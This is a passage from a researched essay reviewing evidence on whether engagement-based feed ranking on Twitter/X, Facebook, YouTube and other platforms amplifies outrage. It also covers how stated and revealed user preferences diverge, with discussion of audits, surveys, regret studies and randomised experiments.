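Psychologists at Yale studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users to see whether likes and retweets teach people to express outrage. Users whose outrage drew more likes and retweets were more likely to express outrage later. This pattern could have had other causes, such as a news story that angered both the user and the audience, so the psychologists ran two experiments, with 240 participants in total, in which they controlled the feedback. Rewarding outrage again led to more of it. Users also matched the level of outrage around them. In politically extreme networks,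 where outrage was already common, they responded less to likes, perhaps because they could already see what others expected.

A ranking can affect this learning because it influences how many people react to a post and which posts a user thinks are typical. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* tested the second effect in four experiments with 7,295 participants and a simulated feed. When the researchers ranked the feed by engagement, it contained a disproportionate share of moral and emotional political posts that favoured the reader's own side. Participants then overestimated how normal it was to write such posts, which helped explain why they intended to write more of them. A "bridging" ranking, which favours posts that appeal across political divides, reduced the number of such posts but made participants underestimate how common some of them were. The researchers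 designed these rankings themselves, so the experiments show that ranking by engagement can have these effects, but not that any company's feed does.

Readers can also get a false impression of a forum without any ranking, because a few people write so much. Suppose 97 members each post one polite comment a day, and three others each post 20, half of them hostile. Then 30 of the 157 daily comments, or 19%, are hostile, although only 3% of members write any hostile comments. A reader who assumes each comment comes from a different person will greatly overestimate how many members are hostile.

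In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (2025), Lee, Neumann and colleagues surveyed 1,090 Americans, who guessed on average that 43% of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments. The true figure was about 3%. An engagement ranking might make these few hostile posters more prominent than a newest-first feed would, if their hostility draws replies. It might also make them less prominent if, like X's ranking, it limits repeated posts by one author.

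### What counts of shares leave out

If angry posts draw more replies and shares than calm ones, a ranking that rewards predicted replies and shares will tend to promote outrage unless another part of the score offsets the advantage. A platform might heavily penalise predicted reports, as X does, or give angry reactions no weight, as Facebook eventually did. Studies of wording and sharing can't establish whether deployed rankings promote outrage, or by how much, because they don't measure what a ranking shows to whom.

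The counts also reflect past rankings. Suppose 2% of the people who see a post share it, whether it is angry or calm. If the ranking shows the angry post to 3,000 people and the calm one to 2,000, the angry post gets 60 shares and the calm one 40. A researcher who sees only the shares would conclude that angry posts are 50% more shareable, even though readers shared both at the same rate. Adjusting for the author's follower count does not solve this problem, because not all followers see the post and people who don't follow the author may. Burton and colleagues list interference from platforms' algorithms among the weaknesses of social media data. The Upworthy records avoid this problem because they include the number of times each item was shown.

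Popularity may make people angrier. PsyPost's *Virality on social media intensifies moral panics according to new study* describes research by Curtis Puryear and colleagues on tweets about climate change, immigration and COVID-19, in which widely shared tweets often drew more angry replies. They suggest that a warning about a threat to society provokes more outrage as it spreads, and they followed up with experiments on nearly 1,500 people. If they are right, a ranking that makes a post popular for any reason could also make its replies angrier, and researchers would find anger and popularity together even if anger had not caused the popularity. To separate these effects, researchers have to change what people see, as they have done by hiding toxic posts and by switching whole rankings on Bluesky, a smaller rival to X.

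### Reading compared with liking and sharing

Most studies of engagement count likes and shares because these are publicly visible, while reading is not. *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement* (Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan, 2026) used an imitation social network to record both. Nearly 4,500 people took part across one British and three American studies, and each spent two minutes with a feed of 100 or 120 real political posts, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. The posts appeared in random order, so no ranking shaped what people saw, and the like and share counts under each post were also random. The feed cut every post off after about 100 characters, and people had to click "Read more" to see the rest.

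People's politics hardly predicted what they chose to read. A participant one standard deviation further to the right had only 8% higher odds of opening a right-leaning post rather than a left-leaning one. For likes and shares, the odds were about 90% higher. The gap was wider in the American sample that best matched the population, where the odds were roughly three times as high for likes and 3.6 times as high for shares.

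A platform that judged these people by their likes would conclude that they wanted a much more one-sided feed than their reading suggests. Reading does not imply endorsement, since someone may open an opponent's post out of curiosity or to find something to object to. But the choice of which behaviour to count as a revealed preference greatly changes what a ranking system infers about the same person.

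The difference may be smaller on real platforms, where names, photographs and familiar accounts make an author's politics more obvious. People may therefore skip more of the other side's posts without opening them. Barrie and colleagues measured the political leaning of posts but not their anger, so their results do not show whether people open angry posts more readily than calm ones.

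## Audits that compare ranked and unranked feeds

Researchers can isolate the effect of ranking by collecting a ranked feed and a chronological feed for the same user at the same moment. The user follows the same accounts in both, so her choice of accounts cannot explain why one feed is angrier. Twitter suited this design because it offered both feeds, as X still does.

### Anger in Twitter's ranked feed

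Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited the feeds of 806 American Twitter users between 11 and 27 February 2023. They recruited participants through CloudResearch Connect, a website for paid research work. Participants had to use Twitter at least a few times a week and follow at least 50 accounts. Each installed a browser extension that copied the top of their ranked feed while covering the screen, so that they didn't see the tweets early. At the same time, the researchers fetched the newest tweets from the accounts each participant followed from Twitter's servers. They left out advertisements and private tweets.

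Participants then answered questions about the first ten tweets from each feed, mixed together in random order. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both feeds, according to an earlier version of the paper (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). The survey took about half an hour and paid $10. People could take part up to four times, and the final data contain 1,730 completed surveys.

For every tweet, participants rated how angry, anxious, sad and happy the author seemed, and how much of each emotion the tweet made them feel. They also said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they said which way it leaned, whether it expressed hostility towards the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and on the right.

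| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets only | +0.37 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 |
| Partisanship (distance from the political centre) | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
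| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like it | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like it, political tweets only | −0.18 |

One standard deviation (SD) here is the usual spread between participants' chronological feeds. If those feeds follow a bell curve, an increase of 0.47 SD would make a feed of average anger angrier than about 68% of them. The increase of 0.75 SD for political tweets would make it angrier than about 77%.

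The figure for out-group animosity could be misleading because Milli and colleagues counted every non-political tweet as containing none. Suppose a chronological feed has two political tweets in ten, one of them hostile, and a ranked feed has four, two of them hostile. The hostile share doubles from 10% to 20%, although political tweets are no more hostile than before. However, the ranking did more than add political tweets. When the researchers compared only political tweets, those in the ranked feed still had angrier authors.

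Milli and colleagues had predicted that the ranked feed would make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because Twitter tested its rankings on whether people returned to the site. Readers did feel slightly happier, but they also felt slightly angrier, sadder and more anxious. Participants' own politics might have affected their judgement of how angry a tweet's author was, so the team also had the language model GPT-4 answer the questions about the tweets' content, with broadly the same results.

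The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more often Democrats (56%, compared with 43%). This matters less than it might because the main political effects appeared separately among left-leaning and right-leaning participants, except that left-leaning participants' feelings about their own side did not change significantly.

Participants also had to consider every tweet, including many they would normally have scrolled past. Ten tweets are about a third of a typical session, judging by a separate audit by Bouchaud and colleagues in which people viewed 30 on average. That audit also found that Twitter's ranking favoured emotional tweets.

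The reported feelings about the other side are the weakest part of the evidence. Participants gave them straight after reading each tweet, and such feelings can fade within hours, so the drop of 0.17 SD does not measure lasting affective polarization. The comparison may also understate the influence of ranking, since any angry tweets that users wrote to suit it were in the chronological feed too.

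### What participants said they wanted

Overall, participants wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, but among political tweets they wanted the ranked ones less. The ranking was therefore probably better than chronological order at choosing non-political tweets that they wanted.

Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. When asked, though, people barely favoured it, and for politics they favoured the chronological feed. This is direct evidence that revealed and stated preferences can diverge over the same kind of material.

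It is less clear why people rejected the political tweets. Anger is one possible reason. The ranked feed also included tweets by strangers, and some participants may have wanted fewer political opinions from people they did not follow. Others may have felt they should not want angry tweets. The averages do not distinguish between these reasons.

### Re-sorting the same tweets by stated preference

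Milli and colleagues used participants' answers to build a third feed. A tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want them. The researchers filled the feed with the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. It contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and out-group animosity than Twitter's ranked feed, and more happiness.

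Most of the re-sorted feed's political improvement came from showing fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents. The feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own party, but about the same amount towards the opposing party.

Suppose a Democrat's Twitter feed includes two tweets by Republicans insulting Democrats and two by Democrats insulting Republicans. She says she wants to see the second pair but not the first. A feed re-sorted by her answers has half as many insults, but they are all aimed at Republicans, and it no longer has any tweets by Republicans. On average, the re-sorted feed did not differ significantly from Twitter's in how it made readers feel about either party.

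Milli and colleagues' result complicates the idea that engagement captures impulses and surveys capture better judgement. They contrast it with Agan and colleagues' research on Facebook, which studied groups defined by race or religion. In that research, ranking by engagement showed people more of their own group, and ranking by stated preference showed them less. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate choice, which Kleinberg's model would attribute to the reflective self.

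A small change to the method avoided most of the drawback. Because readers could give only three possible answers, many tweets had the same score. In a second version, the researchers broke these ties in favour of tweets without out-group animosity. That feed contained much less hostility and did not increase exposure to the reader's own side.

The test used a small pool of tweets. Each participant had about 18 after duplicates were removed, roughly half of them chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking, and the new feed kept ten. People might welcome polite tweets from the other party if a platform searched all its tweets for them. The researchers also did not show anyone the finished feed, so they could not observe whether people would use it less or come to regret its narrowness.

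### Which accounts gained

Another way to audit a ranking is to measure which accounts it shows to more people. Huszár and colleagues did this using a group of nearly 2 million accounts that Twitter had randomly selected to stay on the chronological timeline. They found that ranking amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that it favoured politically extreme groups. Their randomised experiment was far larger than any outside audit, but it measured the reach of political accounts, not the anger of their posts. A ranking could favour each politician's angriest tweets without changing any party's reach.

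In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Milli's data account by account to look for the causes of the rightward tilt. About three quarters of the participants leaned left, so the researchers matched all 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Right-leaning accounts gained exposure in the ranked feeds of Democrats, Republicans and independents.

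The ranked feeds also drew on far fewer accounts, about 11,800 compared with 22,900. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter four months earlier, appeared in 94 of the 376 chronological feeds and 179 of the ranked ones. Three days into the data collection, the news site Platformer reported that Musk had created a special system to show people all his tweets first. The Associated Press appeared in 52 chronological feeds and 12 ranked ones. Part of that difference may be because news agencies post around the clock, which makes them more likely to appear in a chronological feed.

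The researchers then estimated which characteristics of 2,667 accounts were associated with gaining or losing exposure. They had a language model label tweets as "agitating" if they stirred up controversy or conflict. Accounts that posted more agitating tweets gained exposure, while those that posted more political tweets lost it. This suggests that the ranking promoted conflict more than politics as such, which fits Milli's finding for political tweets. Accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted gained the most.

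On average, 30% of tweets from right-leaning accounts were agitating, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts and 12% for neutral ones. Musk had also interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as expected by chance. After the researchers adjusted for these and other differences, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage over neutral ones. Left-leaning accounts were still at a disadvantage, so agitation and Musk's attention do not fully explain the political gap.

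These are correlations, and the model's labels were imprecise, agreeing only moderately well with a researcher's hand labels for 200 tweets. Musk may also have noticed certain accounts because the ranking was already showing them to everyone, including him. Given these results, a political difference in reach does not reliably indicate a political rule in the software, because a ranking that rewards quarrels will favour whichever side is quarrelling more.

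### Values in X's For You feed

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American X users in September and October 2024, using quotas for ethnicity, gender and party to make the sample resemble the US population. Participants answered a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring for others and protecting nature. These values come from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz that researchers have tested in many cultures. A browser extension then collected each participant's For You and Following feeds, and a language model labelled the values that posts expressed.

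Epstein and colleagues used posts from followed accounts to estimate how the values expressed in a post relate to its chance of appearing in For You. Posts expressing tradition, obedience to rules or the security of society were more likely to appear, while those expressing care for others, dependability or concern for all people were less likely. Gauthier and colleagues also found that X's feed amplifies conservative content.

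The next step was to compare the values the ranking favoured with the values people held. Epstein and colleagues used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one list reverses the other. For n values it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

where d is the difference between a value's positions in the two lists. Suppose a woman ranks caring first, then nature, tradition and security. The ranking favours nature most, then tradition, then security, with caring last. The differences are 3, 1, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 12, and ρ is 1 − 72/60 = −0.2.

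People's values correlated at 0.302 with those expressed in posts by the accounts they followed, so they had mostly chosen accounts that suited them. Their values had an average correlation of −0.150 with the values that the ranking favoured (−0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans). Even the Democrats' figure is a weak mismatch, since −1 would mean a complete reversal.

A preregistered replication found −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. The mismatch for Democrats therefore looks fairly reliable, but the true figure for Republicans may be slightly above or below zero.

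The gap between the parties could arise even if X treats them the same. The paper appears to estimate a single amplification level for each value across all users. If so, every user's values were compared with the same estimates, and Republicans would score higher simply because they tend to care more about tradition and security. The comparison also excludes posts from accounts users don't follow, which make up much of the For You feed.

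A mismatch in values can also occur without outrage. Someone who cares little for tradition may just be bored by a post about a village's harvest festival. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* described the study as evidence about outrage, but the language model had labelled values, not anger. The link to anger depends on what people do with posts that conflict with their values.

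### From an angry reply to more angry posts

Epstein and colleagues recorded participants' likes, reposts and replies for 24 hours after collecting their feeds. Likes and reposts had correlations of between 0.22 and 0.41 with participants' own values, but the correlations for replies were −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. Stanford's summary that people engage more with content they disagree with was therefore too broad, since only replies showed any sign of this.

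Replies made up 6.8% of the recorded actions, but X gives them a high weight. Suppose a user takes 100 actions, 7 replies and 93 likes. With the weights Twitter published in 2023, the replies contribute 7 × 13.5 = 94.5 points and the likes 93 × 0.5 = 46.5, so the replies account for about two thirds of the total. The real formula applies the weights to predictions of these actions, but the totals would be about the same if the predictions were accurate.

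Epstein and colleagues propose that this creates a loop. A Democrat sees a post that offends her and replies to object. The model then predicts that she is more likely to reply to similar posts and moves them up her feed, so she sees more posts she wants to argue with. Her likes have the opposite effect, but they carry less weight. The loop would be stronger for Democrats if they see more posts on X that conflict with their values, or are more inclined to reply to them.

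The data are consistent with this account but don't establish it. The replies came after the researchers had collected the feeds, so they are only a proxy for earlier habits. People can only reply to posts they see, so a feed full of offensive posts would also produce more angry replies even if the ranking ignored replies. And the values of posts that did well across the platform were closer to those of Republicans, so a model that learns from everybody's behaviour could recommend such posts to Democrats who have never replied to anyone.

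The labelled data also contain very few replies. Of the 961 actions by 149 people, 6.8%, or about 65, were replies, and these were split between the two parties. Epstein and colleagues accept that researchers still need to test the mechanism causally and with far more data. X could run a causal test by setting the reply weight to zero for a random group of users and checking whether posts that conflict with their values become rarer. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein declined to speculate about why the mismatch was larger for Democrats.

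One possible remedy is to rank posts directly by values, as Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) do in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*. Epstein warned 404 Media that such feeds could become "value echo chambers", and Milli's re-sorted feed had much the same drawback.

### X's answer

X did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment, but Nikita Bier, its former head of product, answered the study in a post on X in August 2026. He largely confirmed the proposed mechanism, writing that "The largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor." Ragebait is posts designed to make people angry enough to respond. He said staff had known that angry replies were causing people to see more of it. But he said this was no longer true, because in July X had given the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, which had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

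Bier's admission is valuable because he was in a position to know and had no obvious reason to invent a flaw in a product he had run. It is also better evidence for the loop than the 65 or so replies in the study. His claim to have fixed the problem is less well supported, because he did not define ragebait, give figures or describe a test in the post, and no outside researcher appears to have checked the claim.

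The published code does not quite match his description. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 on friends' original posts, which makes the weight four times as large, not fifteen. Bier gave another reason when he announced what was probably the same change on 13 July. According to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026), he said the algorithm had been missing data on mutual follows, so friends appeared less often in people's replies and the reply section felt more like a "battleground" with strangers.

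The change could reduce ragebait if friends' posts displace strangers' provocations from the feed. But it does not lower the scores of those provocations, and it raises the score of a friend's angry post as much as that of a friend's holiday photo if the predicted chance of a reply is the same.

One user's count is the nearest thing to an outside measurement. In *twitter thoughts for you* (2026), a heavy user of X reports that accounts he follows supplied 37% of the first 300 posts in his For You feed after the July change, up from 27% in April. The share from accounts he does not follow therefore fell from 73% to 63%. If ragebait had fallen in proportion, he would have seen about 14% less of it, not 90% less. Other users he quotes noticed a much bigger change, including one who put the share of posts from followed accounts at 90%. None of these users counted angry posts, so a 90% drop in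 ragebait remains possible but unsupported.

### Separating the recommender from the user

A real person's ranked feed reflects years of their own behaviour. If a man's feed is full of angry pundits, an audit of his account can show that the system ranked their posts above newer ones, but it cannot easily show whether the system pushed those posts on him or correctly predicted that he would seek them out. Some researchers therefore use automated accounts, known as sockpuppets, whose behaviour they control.

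Efstratiou and colleagues describe several audits that compare ranked and unranked feeds on Twitter and X. Bandy and Diakopoulos built automated accounts that imitated members of different communities, and found that the ranked feed showed them more niche partisan accounts and fewer sources with readers in both parties than the unranked feed did. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 automated accounts on X during the 2024 presidential election, and found that right-leaning accounts benefited most from the posts that X recommended from outside the accounts' own networks.

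Researchers use these automated accounts because they have no tastes for a ranking to learn, but this also limits what the audits can show. When X has little data on an account, it has to rely on what other people respond to. A rightward tilt in the recommendations might then reflect the tastes of X's most active users rather than a preference built into the software. Automated accounts also can't show whether a person would rather not have seen a post.

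Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared pairs of automated accounts on YouTube. One account in each pair copied a real person's viewing, while the other followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. Suppose both start with the history of a man who watches a lot of partisan commentary. If the account that copies him then watches more partisan videos than the one that follows recommendations, his own choices explain the difference.

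The accounts that let YouTube choose their videos watched less partisan content than those that copied real people's viewing. The difference was largest when those people had watched the most partisan material. This fits the browsing studies in which people mostly reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

The YouTube result does not contradict the Twitter audits, because the studies used different baselines. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared recommendations with what people chose for themselves, while Milli and colleagues compared a ranked feed with the newest tweets. A recommender could show more anger than a chronological feed and still show less than its most avid viewers would find on their own. The YouTube study also measured partisanship rather than anger, and a politically moderate video can still be angry.

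## What users say about their feeds

Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about tweets one at a time, and the users wanted the political tweets from the ranked feed less than those from the chronological feed. Opinion polls reach a broader range of people, but respondents judge their feeds, or social media as a whole, from memory.

### What people think platforms promote

In *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, Rathje and colleagues asked 511 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity, which kinds of content are likely to go viral and which kinds should. Participants thought that divisive posts, moral outrage and misinformation spread widely but should not. They thought accurate, nuanced and educational posts deserved a wider spread than they get. Answers differed little by political views or time spent on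 social media.

The survey measures people's beliefs about what spreads, which they may have picked up from news reports about algorithms. Its questions also use labels such as "misinformation", and hardly anyone would tell a researcher that misinformation should go viral. Someone who condemns "divisive content" may still welcome a post that insults the party she opposes, as many of Milli's participants did.

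Verasight's *Many Americans say a sizable share of their social feed is negative* (2025) asked 1,000 Americans how much of their feed was "negative and/or distressing", on a scale from 1 (none of it) to 7 (all of it). Verasight reports that 50% said at least half. That includes the 20% who chose the midpoint, and only 29% chose a higher number. The question also covers more than outrage, since news of an earthquake is distressing too.

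Polls that ask about ranking directly find more support for chronological feeds. According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 44% prefer algorithmic feeds and 38% prefer chronological ones. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it, but people who already like it may use social media more. In an earlier YouGov poll, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57% to 16%.

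The result also depends on the question. When YouGov's *Social Media Preferences* asked people to rate each kind of feed separately, 76% called the chronological one good and 48% called the algorithmic one good. Many people find an algorithmic feed acceptable even if they would not choose it first. Some of those who choose a chronological feed may picture only friends' posts, without the accounts that post many times a day. Facebook's staff found that usage dropped immediately when the company turned ranking off.

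Answers to broader questions are even less informative about ranking, because respondents could have been thinking of strangers' posts, family group chats or what they had read about other people's feeds. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) asked 2,177 American adults how various technologies had affected their own lives. For social media, 35% said positively and 30% negatively, compared with 65% and 13% for smartphones. Pew Research Center asked people in 37 countries about social media's effect on society. GZERO Media's *Is social media bad for democracy?* (2026) reports that a median of 68% thought it had made society more polarized.

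### Which sessions people regret

In regret studies, people are asked about particular occasions soon after they happen. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2024) followed 17 Android users in the United States for a week. An app took a screenshot of their phones every five seconds. Each evening participants looked back through their sessions and rated their agreement with "I feel regret about this phone use session" from 1 to 7. A language model then sorted 34,313 screenshots from Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat, TikTok and Reddit by activity, and its labels matched those of human coders about 79% of the time.

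Participants most regretted sessions spent mainly on recommended posts or on comments. They felt somewhat less regret about viewing posts from accounts they followed, and the least about searching and private messaging. Regret was also highest when participants opened the app with no particular goal. When they opened it to communicate with someone, they ended up doing something else on the app more than 60% of the time.

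Guo and colleagues define "recommended" posts as those from accounts the user did not follow. Platforms usually rank posts from followed accounts too, so the study compares posts from followed accounts with posts from other accounts, rather than ranked feeds with unranked ones. The researchers had to drop X because they often could not tell its For You and Following feeds apart in screenshots. One participant complained about obnoxious comments under political news, but the researchers did not measure how angry the posts were.

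In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 1,445 sessions from 21 people over seven days. The gap between how long people had meant to stay and how long they felt they had stayed predicted regret about twice as strongly as the length of the session did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). When the statistical model included both, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18. Regret was also higher at night and after participants had used a productivity app, which fits the theory that what people lose by scrolling depends on what else they could be doing.

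However, participants judged the gap themselves, and those who already regretted a session may have been more likely to say it had lasted longer than planned. The sample was also small and consisted mostly of undergraduates who used social media for more than an hour or two a day. Still, a much larger study by Lukoff and colleagues, summarised by Ahmed and colleagues, found a similar pattern. Across 86,402 sessions of app use, length did not predict how meaningful or problematic people found a session, but opening the app out of habit did.

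These results support Kleinberg's warning against judging value by session length, because an hour that a user planned to spend watching videos looks the same in the log as an hour she had meant to spend asleep.

### Limits people set for themselves

People can express regret without wanting to change anything, so Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested what people do when they get the chance to cut down. In their 2020 experiment, published as *Digital Addiction* (2022), about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

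The economists offered a randomly chosen group $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over about three weeks. This group spent 56 minutes a day less on the apps than people who got no such offer. After the payments stopped, the group still spent 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. This slow return is evidence of habit, because people would have gone back to their old level as soon as the money ended if past use had no effect on present desire.

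Another randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app, with changes taking effect only the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits, yet over twelve weeks they used the apps 22 minutes a day less, a fall of 16%. Such a limit is useless to someone who always stops when she wants to, so the fall suggests that many participants expected to lack self-control.

Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model. The response to payment shows how much people cut back when an hour of use costs them more. The economists used this to convert the effect of the limits into a price, which measures how much temptation people knew they faced. Participants also predicted their own future use, and the amount by which they underestimated it shows how much temptation they failed to foresee. The economists calculated that without temptation, use would fall by 31%, or about three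 quarters of an hour for someone who spends two and a half hours a day on these apps.

The estimate is nearly twice the direct effect of the limits, partly because limits address only the temptation people foresee, and partly because using less today weakens the habit tomorrow. In a 2026 Brookings brief, the same economists therefore attribute about a third of use to self-control problems compounded by habit.

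The estimate that self-control problems explain 31% of use depends on the model's assumptions. The participants had also volunteered for a study that tracked their phones, so they may have been keener than most to cut down. Even so, the estimate leaves more than two thirds of use unexplained by self-control problems, which counts against the claim that people use these apps only because they cannot stop.

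The experiment did not change how anyone's feed was ranked. Participants' self-control problems could come from the ranked feed, but also from notifications, having a phone always within reach, or the habit of opening Instagram in idle moments. The total also includes web browsing. To find out how much is due to ranking, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with people on different feeds and see whether those with newest-first feeds set fewer limits.

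### Paying for everyone to leave

People might use an app they would be better off without because they lack self-control, or because their peers use it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) studied the second possibility among students who use TikTok and Instagram.

Economists often value a free product by asking how much money people would need to give it up. Bursztyn and colleagues asked college students how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed. On average, users wanted $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. By this measure, both platforms provide a lot of value.

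The researchers then asked about a plan in which other students at the same university would also deactivate their accounts. On average, users would pay $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. The students' choices could have real consequences, so a careless answer could cost them money.

The two answers are compatible if being the only one to leave is very unpleasant. If a world without TikTok is valued at $0, the average user is at −$28 when everyone is on TikTok, because she would pay $28 to escape that world. Leaving alone would require another $59 in compensation, which puts her at −$87. She therefore keeps her account, although she would prefer a world without TikTok. For Instagram, the values are −$10 if everyone stays and −$57 if she leaves alone.

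The working paper version of Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) reports that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users would be better off if the platform did not exist. The version published in the American Economic Review also reports that welfare is positive by the standard measure but negative once effects on non-users are included.

A company could not detect this loss with an ordinary A/B test, because everyone else has an account no matter which group a user is in.

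Ranking is not necessarily the cause of this trap. The trap would also exist if a university's students arranged all their parties on a platform with a newest-first feed, because anyone who left would miss the parties. A ranked feed might make it worse by making the platform more absorbing, or better by making it more enjoyable. The experiment measured how much college students valued a whole platform, and they had to imagine a campus without it. Some may have been willing to pay because they thought leaving would be good for their classmates.

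### Stated preferences as a standard

Critics who say that feeds give people something other than what they want usually rely on stated preferences. These have faults too, including people's tendency to give the answer they think is proper. To reduce that tendency, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 to choose news posts for an imaginary person. Participants prioritised accuracy and diversity, and considered the results more satisfying than a feed built for engagement. But this method may also invite proper answers, because people may choose more responsibly for others than for themselves.

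Kim and colleagues interviewed only people whose survey answers showed a gap between what they engaged with and what they said they wanted. This excluded four of the 38 otherwise eligible people, so by the study's measure such gaps were very common in this age group.

People's descriptions of their interests are also incomplete. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the news categories that 698 users said they were interested in with the ones they clicked on. The stated list included the most-clicked category for 77% of users, but randomly shuffled lists would have included it for 62%. The overlap between stated and clicked categories, measured as the number on both lists divided by the number on at least one, averaged 0.23, compared with 0.16 for shuffled lists.

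What users say they want can differ from what they click on even when they are honest and the clicks aren't mistakes, because nobody can state a preference about a post they have never heard of. Few people who list their interests think of the local flood they will want to read about next week, and a user who asks for fewer posts by strangers does not know which strangers the system would have found for her.

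Behaviour avoids some of these problems. One evening of scrolling produces hundreds of observations, while most users rarely answer a survey. Watching a twenty-minute lecture is also stronger evidence of interest than claiming to like lectures, because it takes twenty minutes. But behaviour is becoming a less reliable sign of interest as people learn how feeds work. According to *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), users now consciously change their behaviour to influence recommendations. A user might swipe past a story about a celebrity's divorce that she would like to read, because she does not want ten more like it.

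Asking people what they want to see can also change how they judge it. In experiments that offered social media users the choice to avoid toxic posts, Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) found that the choice raised users' expectations and led them to examine content more critically. It did not improve their experience, as critics of engagement ranking might expect user control to do. Users can also rate a feed lower after a change that benefits society. When Stray and colleagues tested rankings meant to reduce polarization, users rated their experience very slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations.

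The case for trusting what people do over what they say is weaker when their actions conflict. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, participants would give up an average of about $4 for three weeks' access to the time limits, and the students in the TikTok study would pay to lose their own accounts. Ahmed and colleagues describe a field experiment with 280 users of One Sec, an app that makes people wait briefly before another app opens and lets them turn back. Over six weeks, these users opened the apps it delayed 57% less often. If a woman sets a 30-minute limit at breakfast and overrides it at midnight, both choices are revealed preferences, and we can't tell from the log which one a feed should serve.

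The two-selves model would give priority to her decision at breakfast, though she may have made it out of guilt after reading an article about screen time. Ahmed and colleagues favour a different account of self-control, in which a person weighs reward, effort and alternatives with one system rather than two competing ones, and the result varies from moment to moment. On that account, there is no true self whose wishes a better survey could uncover.

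Clicks and survey answers are both evidence of endorsed value, but clicks tend to give too much weight to whatever is hard to ignore, and survey answers to whatever sounds respectable. A company can be fairly confident when the two agree, and can look for a third kind of evidence when they conflict. For example, if a user says she wants less politics but reads it every night, the app could offer her a feed with less of it and check after a month whether she has kept the setting.

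## Experiments that switch the whole ranking

Researchers test whether ranking changes people by randomly giving some users a ranked feed and others a chronological one, then comparing the two groups after some weeks. They ran large trials of this kind on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, on X in 2023 and on Bluesky in 2024.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, worked with Meta to test chronological feeds on American users of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election campaign. Meta recruited adults through invitations at the top of their feeds. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group on each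 platform saw the newest posts first, while the others kept Meta's ranking.

According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), the research team expected the chronological feed to reduce polarization, but also to reduce knowledge of the campaign and participation in politics.

On Facebook, the chronological feed almost halved the share of content that the team classed as uncivil, but it raised the share from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds. People also saw more political content in the chronological feed, so Meta's ranking apparently favoured uncivil content but not political content. Incivility overlaps only partly with outrage, because a furious post can be politely worded.

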